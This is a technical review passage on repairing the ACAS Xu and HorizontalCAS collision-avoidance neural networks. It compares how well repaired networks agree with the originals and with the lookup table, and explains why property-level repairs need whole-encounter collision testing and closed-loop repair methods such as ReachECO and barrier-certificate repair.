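Memory is unlikely to be a problem for any of these designs. The 45 ACAS Xu networks together have about 600,000 parameters, or 2.4 MB at four bytes each. Adding a patch of equal size to every network would bring the total to 4.8 MB, far below the limit of about 120 MB for older avionics. The self-correcting layer only stores the properties. Running time is a greater concern for REASSURE, which computes every patch for every input, including the many inputs that no patch affects.

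## Checking agreement with the original network and with the table

A proof that a repaired network satisfies its property does not establish whether the repair changed the network's advice on other inputs. Network fidelity compares the repaired network with the original. Table fidelity is the share of test inputs for which a network gives the same advisory as the lookup table it imitates. Published figures for the repaired ACAS Xu networks measure only network fidelity, because the table data are not public.

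### Why the two measures can disagree

Suppose that a network and the table agree on 950 out of 1,000 states. The following table shows how three different repairs would score:

| Effect of the repair | Network fidelity | Table fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100% | 95.0% |
| Turns 5 correct advisories into wrong ones | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Turns 40 correct advisories into wrong ones | 96.0% | 91.0% |
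| Turns 40 wrong advisories into correct ones | 96.0% | 99.0% |

The last two repairs have the same network fidelity, although one does serious damage and the other removes most of the network's errors. Choosing a repair from the table by network fidelity alone would mean choosing the one that breaks five correct advisories.

Network fidelity is still useful because it bounds how much a repair can lower table fidelity. Each changed advisory can add or remove at most one agreement with the table, so a repair that changes 0.5% of the advisories can raise or lower table fidelity on the same inputs by at most 0.5 percentage points. This bound applies only to the tested inputs, and it does not show whether the repair made the advice better or worse.

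Most ACAS Xu repairs that involve training, including those by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, also take their training labels from the original network. They therefore train the repaired network to reproduce the faulty network's scores and then test how closely it does so. Both steps treat any error the original network made relative to the table as a correct answer.

Boetius and colleagues avoid part of this problem by removing counterexamples from their test inputs, so a repaired network isn't penalized for correcting them. But their experiment covered only φ2. N(2,9) also violates φ8, and one of its known φ8 violations is at an input where it disagrees with the lookup table. If the test inputs included such violations, a φ2 repair of N(2,9) would have scored higher for preserving them.

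### Published figures for network fidelity

Three groups have published detailed figures for most of the faulty networks. Boetius and colleagues compared each repaired network with the original on a grid of more than 24 million inputs. Yang and colleagues, who retrain on exact reachable sets, used 5,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the full range. They also tested ART, which trains on bounds. Dong and colleagues, who use modified copies of the network for faulty boxes, tested each task on 10,000 inputs from the property's region.

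| Repair method | Test inputs for each network or task | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample loop | Grid of over 24 million | 96.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Exact sets | 5,000 from the full range | 98.66% | 99.74% | 100% |
| Exact sets, with a penalty for changed outputs | 5,000 from the full range | 99.38% | 99.83% | 100% |
| ART without splitting | 5,000 from the full range | 88.74% | 94.87% | 99.92% |
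| ART with splitting | 5,000 from the full range | 90.38% | 96.23% | 99.92% |
| Modified copies for faulty boxes | 10,000 from the property's region | 91.67% | 97.51% | 99.97% |

The figures for the counterexample loop are for the verifier that stops at the first counterexample. With this verifier, the loop repaired all 34 networks. Boetius and colleagues report a median of 99.5%, and the average of 99.4% is calculated from their individual results. They say their repaired networks performed about as well as those in the original SpecRepair experiments.

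The four rows with 5,000 inputs are directly comparable because they come from one study that used the same networks and the same kind of test. Retraining on exact sets changed about 0.3% of the advisories on average, and ART changed between 4% and 5%. Yang and colleagues also tracked agreement during training. With ART, it dropped quickly at first, in some cases to below 20%, and then recovered. They suspect that ART first finds a safe network that differs greatly from the original and then relearns the original's behaviour from the sampled data.

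The penalty for changed outputs prevented only four or five changes among the 5,000 advisories on average. Even if none of 5,000 random inputs has a new advisory, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.06% of all inputs do.

The grid results can reasonably be compared with those for exact sets, but only roughly. Both tests appear to cover the full input range and estimate how much of it kept the same advisory. But a grid that includes the ends of each range gives extreme values more weight than random sampling does. The networks in the exact-set tests also include N(1,9) and had to satisfy all their properties, while those repaired with the counterexample loop had to satisfy only φ2. A difference of 0.3 percentage points between the averages is too small to rank the two methods.

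The 97.51% figure from Dong and colleagues measures agreement only inside the property's region, where all the test inputs lie and the only place where the method changes anything. Over the full input range, agreement would therefore be close to 100% for φ2, whose region is tiny. The figure is an average over their 36 ACAS Xu tasks and excludes their image classifiers. The samples follow a Gaussian distribution, so some parts of the region count more than others. The figure may also measure agreement on the lowest-ranked advisory rather than the one the network issues.

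Agreement in this test depends partly on how much of the region needed repair. N(5,1) had the most faulty boxes (22) and the lowest agreement (91.67%), while N(5,3) had the fewest faulty boxes (two) and the highest agreement (99.97%). The number of boxes predicts agreement only roughly, though. N(2,2) and N(2,3) each had 20, but their agreement was 92.91% and 98.12%.

ART scored about 94% in Leino and colleagues' tests and 94.8% in Chi and colleagues', both close to the 94.87% for ART without splitting. This suggests that Chi and colleagues also sampled the full range. If so, their 86.6% for CARE can be compared with the averages in the table above and is lower than all of them. Sun and colleagues found no such harm from CARE, but they may have sampled a different part of the input space or counted any permitted advisory as correct.

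No comparable figure exists for ProRepair or for Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair of N(2,9). Ma and colleagues report no accuracy for ProRepair on ACAS Xu, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's drawdown test probably covered only φ8's region.

### Small score changes and changed advisories

Boetius and colleagues also report the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between the original and repaired networks' scores. The median for the 34 networks was 0.11. The error is a poor guide to how many advisories changed:

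| Network | Mean score error | Advisories unchanged | Advisories changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(2,9) | 0.14 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| N(4,9) | 0.14 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The scores changed by the same amount on average, but N(4,9) changed about 18 times as many advisories. An advisory changes only if a different score becomes the lowest. A change of 0.14 has no effect on the advisory when the two lowest scores are far apart, but a much smaller change is enough when they are nearly equal.

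The networks that kept the fewest of their advisories in the experiment were N(4,9) at 96.4%, N(3,9) at 97.5% and N(5,9) at 98.9%. Every other network kept at least 99.2%. The three lowest networks are all for 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation. Their results were nearly the same with other sources of counterexamples, so chance during training is unlikely to explain them. The choice of advisory may matter less when so much time is left, so that the advisories' scores lie closer together. However, N(2,9) is for the same time and does not fit this pattern.

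One result looks like an error. When SpecAttack supplied the counterexamples, N(2,7) kept only 14.5% of its advisories, compared with 99.5% when the verifier supplied them, yet the mean score errors were almost identical, at 0.16 and 0.17. The low figure could be a misprint, or it could be real if many of the network's scores are close together and this repair happened to shift them in a direction that changed the advisories. Comparing the two repaired networks' advisories on the same grid would show which explanation is right. In either case, the published median of 99.6% for SpecAttack would not reveal such a failure.

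### What 99.5% agreement can hide

On a grid of 24 million inputs, agreement of 99.5% leaves 120,000 changed advisories. How much these changes matter depends on where in the grid they occur and which advisory replaced which.

Few of the 120,000 changes can lie in φ2's region. The grid probably has 30 values for each of the five inputs, since 30⁵ is 24.3 million. If the values are evenly spaced and include the ends of the ranges, only about 11,000 grid points fall in that region. Even if the repair changed every advisory there, about nine-tenths of the changes would be side effects at inputs where φ2 does not apply.

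Side effects are likely to cluster along decision boundaries, where the network switches from one advisory to another, because the two lowest scores are nearly equal there. On the assumed grid, neighbouring distances are about 2,100 feet apart, and the other four inputs have 30⁴, or 810,000, combinations. Suppose that for each combination the network advises COC beyond a certain distance and a turn within it. Moving this boundary inwards by one grid step changes one advisory, so with 120,000 changes the repair could delay the turn by 2,100 feet for about 15% of combinations. At a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, the turn advisory would come about two seconds later.

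For N(4,9), a change of 3.6% means about 864,000 changed advisories, enough to move the boundary by one step for every combination. These are worst cases, since the real changes may be spread over several boundaries and go in both directions, but the percentage alone is not enough to rule them out. It also gives every grid point the same weight, even though any encounter that leads to a turn must cross the boundary between COC and a turn. Simulation is needed to show how a delay affects an encounter.

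Changes near a boundary may also be harmless, because where the table gives two advisories almost equal scores, choosing the other one is almost as good by the table's own calculation. But in repair papers only the network's scores are available. If the network is wrong about the state, its two lowest scores may be nearly equal where the table's scores for the same advisories clearly differ. With the table, one could measure the harm from each change directly, as the difference between the table's scores for the old and new advisories. None of the repair tests discussed here reports this measure.

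### Tests with real table data

Researchers can use HorizontalCAS to compare repaired networks with a table. In a 2021 preprint on exact reachable sets, Yang and colleagues trained 45 networks with the public HorizontalCAS code and data, and each agreed with the training data on over 94% of advisories. Eleven of the networks violated at least one of three properties modelled on those for ACAS Xu.

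The repair differs from the version for ACAS Xu because it can use the table data. In each round, the method adds the corrected corners of the unsafe sets to the original training data. It accepts a network only if it satisfies all three properties and its accuracy is at least 93%. All 11 repairs succeeded:

| Networks | Rounds | Time in seconds | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
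| N(1,7) | 14 | 1,086.4 | +1.54 |
| N(2,6) | 11 | 504.2 | +2.25 |
| The other nine | 2 or 3 | 7.9 to 59.3 | −0.31 to +1.30 |

Yang and colleagues report how much each network's accuracy changed, but not its exact value before or after repair. Accuracy was above 94% before repair. It rose in ten of the 11 networks and fell by 0.31 points in the other, N(5,2), so it stayed above about 93.7% in all of them. The average change was a gain of 0.8 points.

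The gains probably come from additional training on the table data. The two networks that needed the most rounds also gained the most, which fits this explanation. Separating the effect of the repair from that of the extra training would require training the original networks for the same number of extra rounds without the corrected examples. If those networks gained more than the repaired ones, that would suggest the repair reduced the gains, which the published figures don't show.

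The properties were also easy to satisfy without changing any advisory. The highest score wins in these networks, and all three properties require only that COC not have the lowest score. The property for a distant, slow intruder is the counterpart of φ2. The other two concern an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet directly ahead and seem to be modelled on φ3 and φ4. In the public ACAS Xu networks, where the lowest score wins, φ3 and φ4 rule out advising COC in such encounters. Yang and colleagues appear to have kept the wording without reversing the inequality. Their versions allow COC, and a network could violate them by sensibly ranking COC last when a collision is close.

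It is also unclear how closely their networks match HorizontalCAS. The published system has 40 networks with three inputs and fixed speeds, whereas they describe 45 networks with five inputs, including both speeds, and 300 hidden units each. They may have adapted the code to produce a larger table, but they do not say so.

Fu and Li's HorizontalCAS experiment is a stricter test in one respect, because their property requires a specific advisory. REASSURE and PRDNN both repaired every faulty region, so checking the property alone would not have distinguished them. However, agreement with the table fell from 97.9% to 97.8% with REASSURE and to 85.6% with PRDNN.

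In these experiments, the HorizontalCAS networks disagreed with their training data on about 2% to 6% of advisories before any repair. If the public ACAS Xu networks are similar, they may already disagree with their table several times as often as the better repair methods change their advice. Network fidelity would then count those errors as correct. Neither experiment can confirm that the public networks disagree with their table this often.

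A property also conflicts with the table if the table gives a forbidden advisory anywhere in the property's region, because no network can then match the table everywhere and satisfy the property. With HorizontalCAS, this is easy to check before the repair by looking up the table's advisories in the region. The property causes any loss of table fidelity at the conflicting states, so only loss at other states results from the repair method.

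### A more informative check

The published tests mostly sample either the full input range or the property's region. Each choice leaves a large gap. Uniform samples almost never fall in φ2's region, and samples taken only inside it cannot reveal changes anywhere else. A repair should therefore have separate scores for at least two sets of inputs:

- Near samples come from the property's region and a margin around it. They show whether the repair changed more than it had to and whether its effects spread across the region's border.
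- Far samples come from the rest of the input range. Some should be uniform, and others should lie close to the original network's decision boundaries, where a small shift in the scores is most likely to matter.

Averaging the two sets together would again hide the results for the near samples. The sample also has to be large enough to support the claim. Showing with 95% confidence that a repair changed fewer than 0.01% of advisories requires about 30,000 random samples with no changes.

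The report on each set should also break the changes down by type. With five advisories, there are 20 possible changes, which fall into four groups:

| Original advisory | Repaired advisory | Possible changes | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any turn | COC | 4 | The network withdraws or delays a warning |
| COC | Any turn | 4 | The network adds a warning or gives it earlier |
| Left turn | Right turn, or the reverse | 8 | The network reverses the direction of the turn |
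| Weak turn | Strong turn on the same side, or the reverse | 4 | The network changes how sharply to turn |

A repair that changes 1,000 weak left advisories to strong left has the same network fidelity as one that changes 1,000 strong left advisories to strong right. The published averages do not distinguish between these two changes, although the second is much more likely to be dangerous.

If the table is available, each change should also be labeled by whether the original advisory, the repaired one, or neither matches the table. This would separate corrected errors from new ones and from changes between two wrong advisories. For retraining methods, a fair comparison also needs a control network that receives the same amount of extra training without the repair.

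Sampling should be combined with a new proof of every property that applies to the network. The proofs by Boetius and colleagues cover only φ2. φ1 limits COC's score to 1,500 on the same inputs, so the repair directly alters scores that φ1 restricts. A repair that lowers COC's score should not break φ1, but training can change the scores in other ways.

In another experiment from their 2021 preprint, Yang and colleagues repaired networks that control a simulated rocket landing. Repairing one property occasionally caused new violations of the other, which never happened in their HorizontalCAS experiment. They attribute the difference to the properties' input regions, which are next to each other for the rocket and far apart for HorizontalCAS. The method rechecked both properties in every round, so it could find and remove the new violations before it finished.

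A verifier could also check agreement by treating the original and repaired networks, run side by side, as one larger network and searching a box of inputs for a point where their advisories differ. If there is no such point, the two networks agree throughout the box, which sampling cannot prove. Near a decision boundary, almost any change in the scores will produce a difference, so these proofs would mostly succeed away from the boundaries. The boxes where they fail would show where to take more samples.

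## Testing repaired networks in whole encounters

Fidelity to the original network or to the table measures agreement on single decisions. An encounter can involve more than a hundred decisions, and each turn changes the state in which the system makes the next one. A repaired network could therefore agree with the original on 99.5% of inputs and still lead to more or fewer collisions.

### How one decision leads to the next

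Once a second, the closed loop goes through the same steps:

1. The system measures the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft.
2. The previous advisory and the time τ until loss of vertical separation select one of the 45 networks.
3. That network computes five scores, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest.
4. The ownship turns at the advised rate for a second while both aircraft fly on.
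5. The new positions and headings form the next state, and the advisory just issued becomes the previous advisory.

In one encounter that Bak and Tran traced for 75 seconds, the system used ten of the 45 networks. It started with N(1,8), then switched to N(1,7), which advised weak right. That advisory made the system switch to N(3,7), and the encounter ended with N(5,3), N(5,2) and N(5,1).

Suppose a repair had changed N(1,7) so that it advised COC instead of weak right. A second later, the system would have run N(1,7) again instead of N(3,7), with the ownship on a different heading. A repair to one network alone can therefore change which networks run later and which inputs they receive. Fidelity figures for individual networks do not measure this effect, or whether a changed advisory matters, since the system may correct it a second later or continue the new turn for a minute.

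### What φ2 covers in an encounter

φ2 applies only while the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away. The ownship flies at no more than 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at no more than 60, so they approach each other at 1,260 feet per second at most. Even head-on, they need some 44 seconds to meet. The system issues more than forty further advisories in that time, and φ2 places no condition on any of them.

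φ2 also covers few decisions at the start of an encounter. The system advises turns only when the intruder is within 60,760 feet, 4,812 feet beyond φ2's lower distance limit. In a head-on approach, the aircraft cover those 4,812 feet in about four seconds. The first decision in range comes from a network whose previous advisory is COC, to which φ2 does not apply. That leaves three or four decisions, and a repair can satisfy φ2 without changing the advisory in any of them.

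These few decisions could still matter because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. If a repair reversed an early turn, the networks used later might keep turning the ownship the wrong way. Finding out would require following the encounter to its end. Julian and Kochenderfer call properties of this kind "only sanity checks" for the same reason.

### Why acceptable decisions can end in a collision

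A state can be safe and still leave no way to avoid a collision. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) call the set of these states and the unsafe states the losing set. Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce this by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 40 metres to avoid a crash. At 39 metres the cars haven't collided, but full braking can no longer prevent it, so the driver's mistake came earlier.

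The same can happen to a slow aircraft. Suppose the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and an intruder 4,000 feet away is heading straight for the ownship's current position at 1,100 feet per second. The intruder gets there in 3.6 seconds, during which the ownship can move at most 415 feet. A near midair collision means a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation, so if the two aircraft are at the same altitude, none of the five advisories can prevent one.

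A property that restricts only this decision is therefore useless, because every permitted advisory has the same result. A useful property would have to restrict decisions made many seconds earlier, and writing it would first require working out how the encounter continues after each of those decisions.

### Collisions with the original networks

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the original 45 networks avoid collisions under ideal conditions. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and each encounter starts with the intruder out of range.

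Their method rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before running a network, so that every state in the same grid cell gets the same advisory. One run of the network then settles the advisory for the whole cell. The analysis works backwards from the collision:

1. It divides all possible collision states into small sets, with a separate case for each previous advisory.
2. For each set, it calculates where the aircraft must have been a second earlier if the ownship had followed that advisory.
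3. It runs the networks on the cells that cover those earlier states and keeps only the cells where a network really gives that advisory.
4. It repeats the last two steps. If it reaches a state with the intruder out of range, it has found a complete path to a collision. If no earlier states remain for any of the sets, the rounded system is safe.

With a coarse grid, there were 1,267,200 sets to check. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. They describe four cases in detail. The last column of the table is calculated from their starting positions and speeds, and shows how close the aircraft would have come if the ownship had flown straight on:

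| Case | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Time from first turn advisory to collision | Final separation (ft) | Closest approach without any turn (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 | 1,113 | 56 seconds | 309 | About 490 |
| Intruder approaching from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 54 seconds | 254 | About 4,300 |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 70 seconds | 499 | About 4,700 |
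| Slower intruder | 111 | 390 | 102 seconds | 471 | About 75 |

Bak and Tran find the second case particularly concerning because the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Every advisory over those 54 seconds was a right turn. None looks odd next to the one before, but together they caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

The fast ownship's collision also appears to result from the turns. On a straight course, the aircraft would have passed about 4,700 feet apart while they still had vertical separation, and would have been about 56,000 feet apart by the time they lost it. This case is less certain than the others because the final separation is only 1.5 feet inside the limit. Bak and Tran also use 50 seconds as the sixth value of τ, while Katz and colleagues use 40, and this value affects when the system switches networks.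 A replay with 40 seconds would show whether the collision still occurs.

In the last case, the system advised weak left for 86 seconds and then switched to strong right. At that moment, the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, and the angle θ jumped from about −179 degrees to 179. The real direction had changed by little more than one degree, but the two values lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause of the collision. A property that only lists permitted outputs for a region cannot require the advice at the two ends to match, so a repair would need a requirement that compares the network's outputs for two inputs.

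Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, averaging 17 collisions per batch. In another 100 batches, where the aircraft started with vertical separation and gradually lost it, the average was 0.07. Nearly all the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. The slowest intruder in any simulated collision flew at 928 feet per second, compared with 390 in the case the backward search found.

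### A satisfied property does not make an encounter safe

Properties φ2, φ7 and φ8 do not apply to any state in the four collisions. φ2 requires an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second, and the fastest ownship in the table flew at 964. φ7 and φ8 apply only to N(1,9) and N(2,9), which the system did not use in any of these encounters.

Chi and colleagues' patch for φ2 switches off when an input leaves the property's region. If a similar repair made all three properties hold without changing anything outside their regions, all four collisions would still happen in exactly the same way. A system can therefore satisfy φ2, φ7 and φ8 everywhere and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

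A violated property does not imply a collision either. Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system is safe for every ownship speed from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which covers every encounter to which φ2 can apply. Their proof used the original networks, most of which violate φ2. So a φ2 repair would remove no known collisions, at least under ideal conditions, and it could create one.

The proof covers the system only with rounded inputs. Without rounding, the networks may give different advice between the grid points. The proof also checks the separation only once a second. At 1,260 feet per second, an intruder can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in 0.8 seconds, so the aircraft could come too close between two checks.

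A φ2 repair that changes shared weights could also affect the four known collisions, even though they lie outside φ2's region. These encounters involve the networks N(2,1), N(3,1) and N(5,1), which all violate φ2. Retraining these networks might remove a collision by accident or cause new ones nearby. Replaying the four encounters with a repaired set of networks would take only a few hundred network runs.

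### What other closed-loop proofs cover

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the original networks forwards in time. They computed bounds on all the positions the aircraft could reach, including those between decisions, so their method avoids the second limit of Bak and Tran's proof. It also needs no rounding.

But they studied a much narrower set of encounters. The aircraft were at the same altitude and flew at 700 and 600 feet per second, and the ownship first detected the intruder at 8,000 feet. They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 small boxes and split a box further if the first proof attempt failed. After about 12 days, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The other 9.7% may or may not lead to collisions, since loose bounds can make a proof fail even when a state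 is safe. The hardest cases were intruders approaching from the front left or front right, where they proved about 75% of the starting states safe.

Clavière and colleagues suggest using the unproved states to generate new training data. Repair would then train the networks on encounters that might end in a collision, instead of starting from the ten properties.

HorizontalCAS has a more complete proof. Julian and Kochenderfer showed that its networks avoid near midair collisions even when the intruder turns and the ownship follows advisories only roughly. The proof assumes fixed speeds for both aircraft and limits on how sharply they can turn. At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran took about a minute to prove that the rounded version of the public ACAS Xu networks is safe, though only for intruders that fly straight. The known collisions therefore depend on the wider range of speeds that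 the ACAS Xu networks accept, so a test of repaired HorizontalCAS networks could easily miss such collisions.

### The missing encounter test

No published study appears to run repaired ACAS Xu or HorizontalCAS networks through simulated or verified encounters. Boetius and colleagues compared networks only on individual inputs, and Yang and colleagues judged their repaired HorizontalCAS networks by safety properties and accuracy on test data. For their other system, a set of rocket-landing controllers, Yang and colleagues used a closed-loop measure, the average reward over whole simulated landings.

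Julian and Kochenderfer come closest to testing changed networks in whole encounters. They report that if a controller is unsafe, one can restore the safety guarantee by adding penalties to its scores while it runs or by lowering the penalty for alerts. They judge these changes by whether the aircraft can collide. But the changes adjust the system's design, so the result does not show what happens when a repair method edits a network to satisfy a property such as φ2.

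A direct test would run each encounter twice, once with the original 45 networks and once with the repaired set, keeping the starting state, intruder path and sensor errors the same. It should count near midair collisions and needless alerts, meaning turns advised in encounters where the aircraft would have stayed safely apart without them. If needless alerts weren't counted, a repair could appear safer only because it advises far more turns.

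The collision counts should compare each encounter with its partner:

| | No collision after repair | Collision after repair |
|---|---|---|
| **No collision before repair** | No change | The repair created a collision |
| **Collision before repair** | The repair removed a collision | The collision remains |

Comparing only the total number of collisions could hide serious harm caused by a repair. If the original networks had 17 collisions in 1.5 million encounters and the repaired ones also had 17, the repair might have changed nothing, or it might have removed all 17 and created 17 others. Bak and Tran make a similar objection to the usual measure of collision risk, which compares the number of collisions with and without the avoidance system.

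If both speeds are drawn uniformly from their full ranges, only about one encounter in 400 has speeds to which φ2 can apply, so a sample of 1.5 million would contain about 3,750 of these. The rest would be useful for finding side effects, but the test would need extra encounters that pass through the region φ2 covers and through states where the two sets of networks disagree.

Even a large random sample can miss collisions that a repair causes. If 1.5 million random encounters produced no new collision, one could conclude with 95% confidence that the repair causes fewer than 2 per million encounters. The original networks had about 11 per million in Bak and Tran's same-altitude simulations, so the repair could have raised that rate by nearly a fifth without the test detecting it.

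The next step would be to repeat the backward analysis with the repaired networks. The analysis only requires running a network, so it also works for decoupled networks, patches and correcting layers, which many verifiers cannot handle. The proof for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. If the proof failed after a φ2 repair, the repair would have created a collision in the rounded system, and replaying the encounter without rounding would show whether the collision is real. Putting the original networks back one at a time could then show which repair was responsible.

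With HorizontalCAS, the lookup table could serve as a third controller in the same encounters. This would show whether a new collision results from the repair or from following the table more closely.

### Repairing the earlier decision

ReachECO, the method that Kresse and colleagues introduce, starts from a failed analysis of the whole closed loop and looks for earlier actions to change. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. The experiments use controllers in the form of logic circuits, which Kresse and colleagues train by gradient descent. The repair proceeds as follows:

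1. Starting from all permitted initial states, ReachECO computes boxes that contain every state the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on.
2. If the action in some box could lead to an unsafe state or a known losing state, ReachECO tries other actions there.
3. If none of them works, it goes back one step and looks for an action that allows a safe continuation for two steps. If that fails too, it goes back another step and requires three safe steps, and so on.
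4. When it has found a safe continuation for every failure, a solver chooses one action for each cell. Two failures may need different actions in the same cell, in which case ReachECO has to search further back.
5. It changes the affected cells and repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

The search has to account for every state an action might lead to. In the car example, braking at 45 metres counts as safe only if the car can avoid a crash from every position and speed it might have a second later. ReachECO can also add newly discovered losing states to its list, so it does not have to search from them again.

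If ReachECO returns a controller, it also returns a proof that the system stays safe for a fixed number of steps, or forever if the set of reachable states stops growing. It may instead report that it found no repair, but this does not prove that a repair is impossible, because its bounds can overestimate which states the system can reach.

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks:

| Task | Controllers proved safe | Extent of the repair | Time for repair and proof |
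|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 5 of 5 | On average, 12.6% of the actions | 19 seconds on average |
| Docking with a target in two dimensions | 3 of 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells | 15, 23 and 65 minutes |
| Steering a car past two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 39 cells | 42 seconds |

The car-following figures are for the largest set of starting states. ReachECO was given only the unsafe states and could use full braking as its alternative action. On a smaller set of starting states, the average time was 163 seconds with no knowledge of the losing states, 29 seconds when ReachECO learned them as it went, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start.

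The steering task shows why simulation is not enough. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a collision, but the forward analysis found a possible collision after three steps. The simulations rarely reached some of the cells that ReachECO changed. The danger in those cells may be real but rare, or it may appear only because the analysis used bounds that were too loose.

Kresse and colleagues also tested REASSURE, Fu and Li's patching tool, on a ReLU network for the car-following task. A verifier used the known losing set to identify the unsafe regions, and REASSURE patched them. The patches changed only 1.2% of the actions, compared with 8.2% for ReachECO with the same information. The ReLU network was safer before repair, which explains at least part of the difference. The verifier could not handle the patched network, so nobody knows whether the repair made the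 whole system safe.

None of the three tasks involves ACAS Xu, and ReachECO does not edit the weights of a ReLU network. However, the rounded system in Bak and Tran's analysis issues one advisory for each cell, so ReachECO could in principle replace the advisory in selected cells without changing the 45 networks.

The length of the encounters would be a problem. On the largest car-following task, repairs required planning at least 11 steps ahead, which was too many for a search that tried several actions at each step. Choosing one of five advisories each second gives about 49 million possible sequences in 11 seconds, and in Bak and Tran's four cases the first turn came 54 to 102 seconds before the collision. However, changing an advisory in the last ten or twenty seconds might be enough. For the fast ownship, Bak and Tran think it would have been enough to stop turning right a few seconds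 before the end.

### Repairing a safety certificate

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different situation, in which a controller already has a proof of safety but a new obstacle that the proof does not cover appears after deployment.

The proof takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state x. It must meet three conditions:

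- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(x′) ≤ λ · B(x) for every state x that is not unsafe, where x′ is the next state under the controller and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and B starts at −4. B is then at most −2 after one step and at most −1 after two. It can never become positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The certificate covers encounters of any length, although each condition involves at most one step.

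When a new obstacle appears, Lv and colleagues draw a box around it and leave the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, they first try to repair only the certificate, using a linear program. If that fails, they adjust the controller and certificate together, and as a last resort they retrain both. They then check the states where the system enters or leaves the box, because two certificates that are valid separately may not be valid when joined at the border.

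The method restored safety in all the tests, which covered four benchmarks and five new obstacles, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases. Where it succeeded, the local repair was 17.3 times as fast. The repairs reduced the controllers' average reward by 16.2%.

ReachECO can repair a controller that has never been safe, while the method of Lv and colleagues must start from a valid certificate. The original ACAS Xu networks cannot have one for their full range of speeds, because a certificate would rule out the collisions that Bak and Tran found. One might exist for ownship speeds above 1,000 feet per second, where the rounded system is safe. For lower ownship speeds, someone would first have to repair the decisions that lead to collisions.
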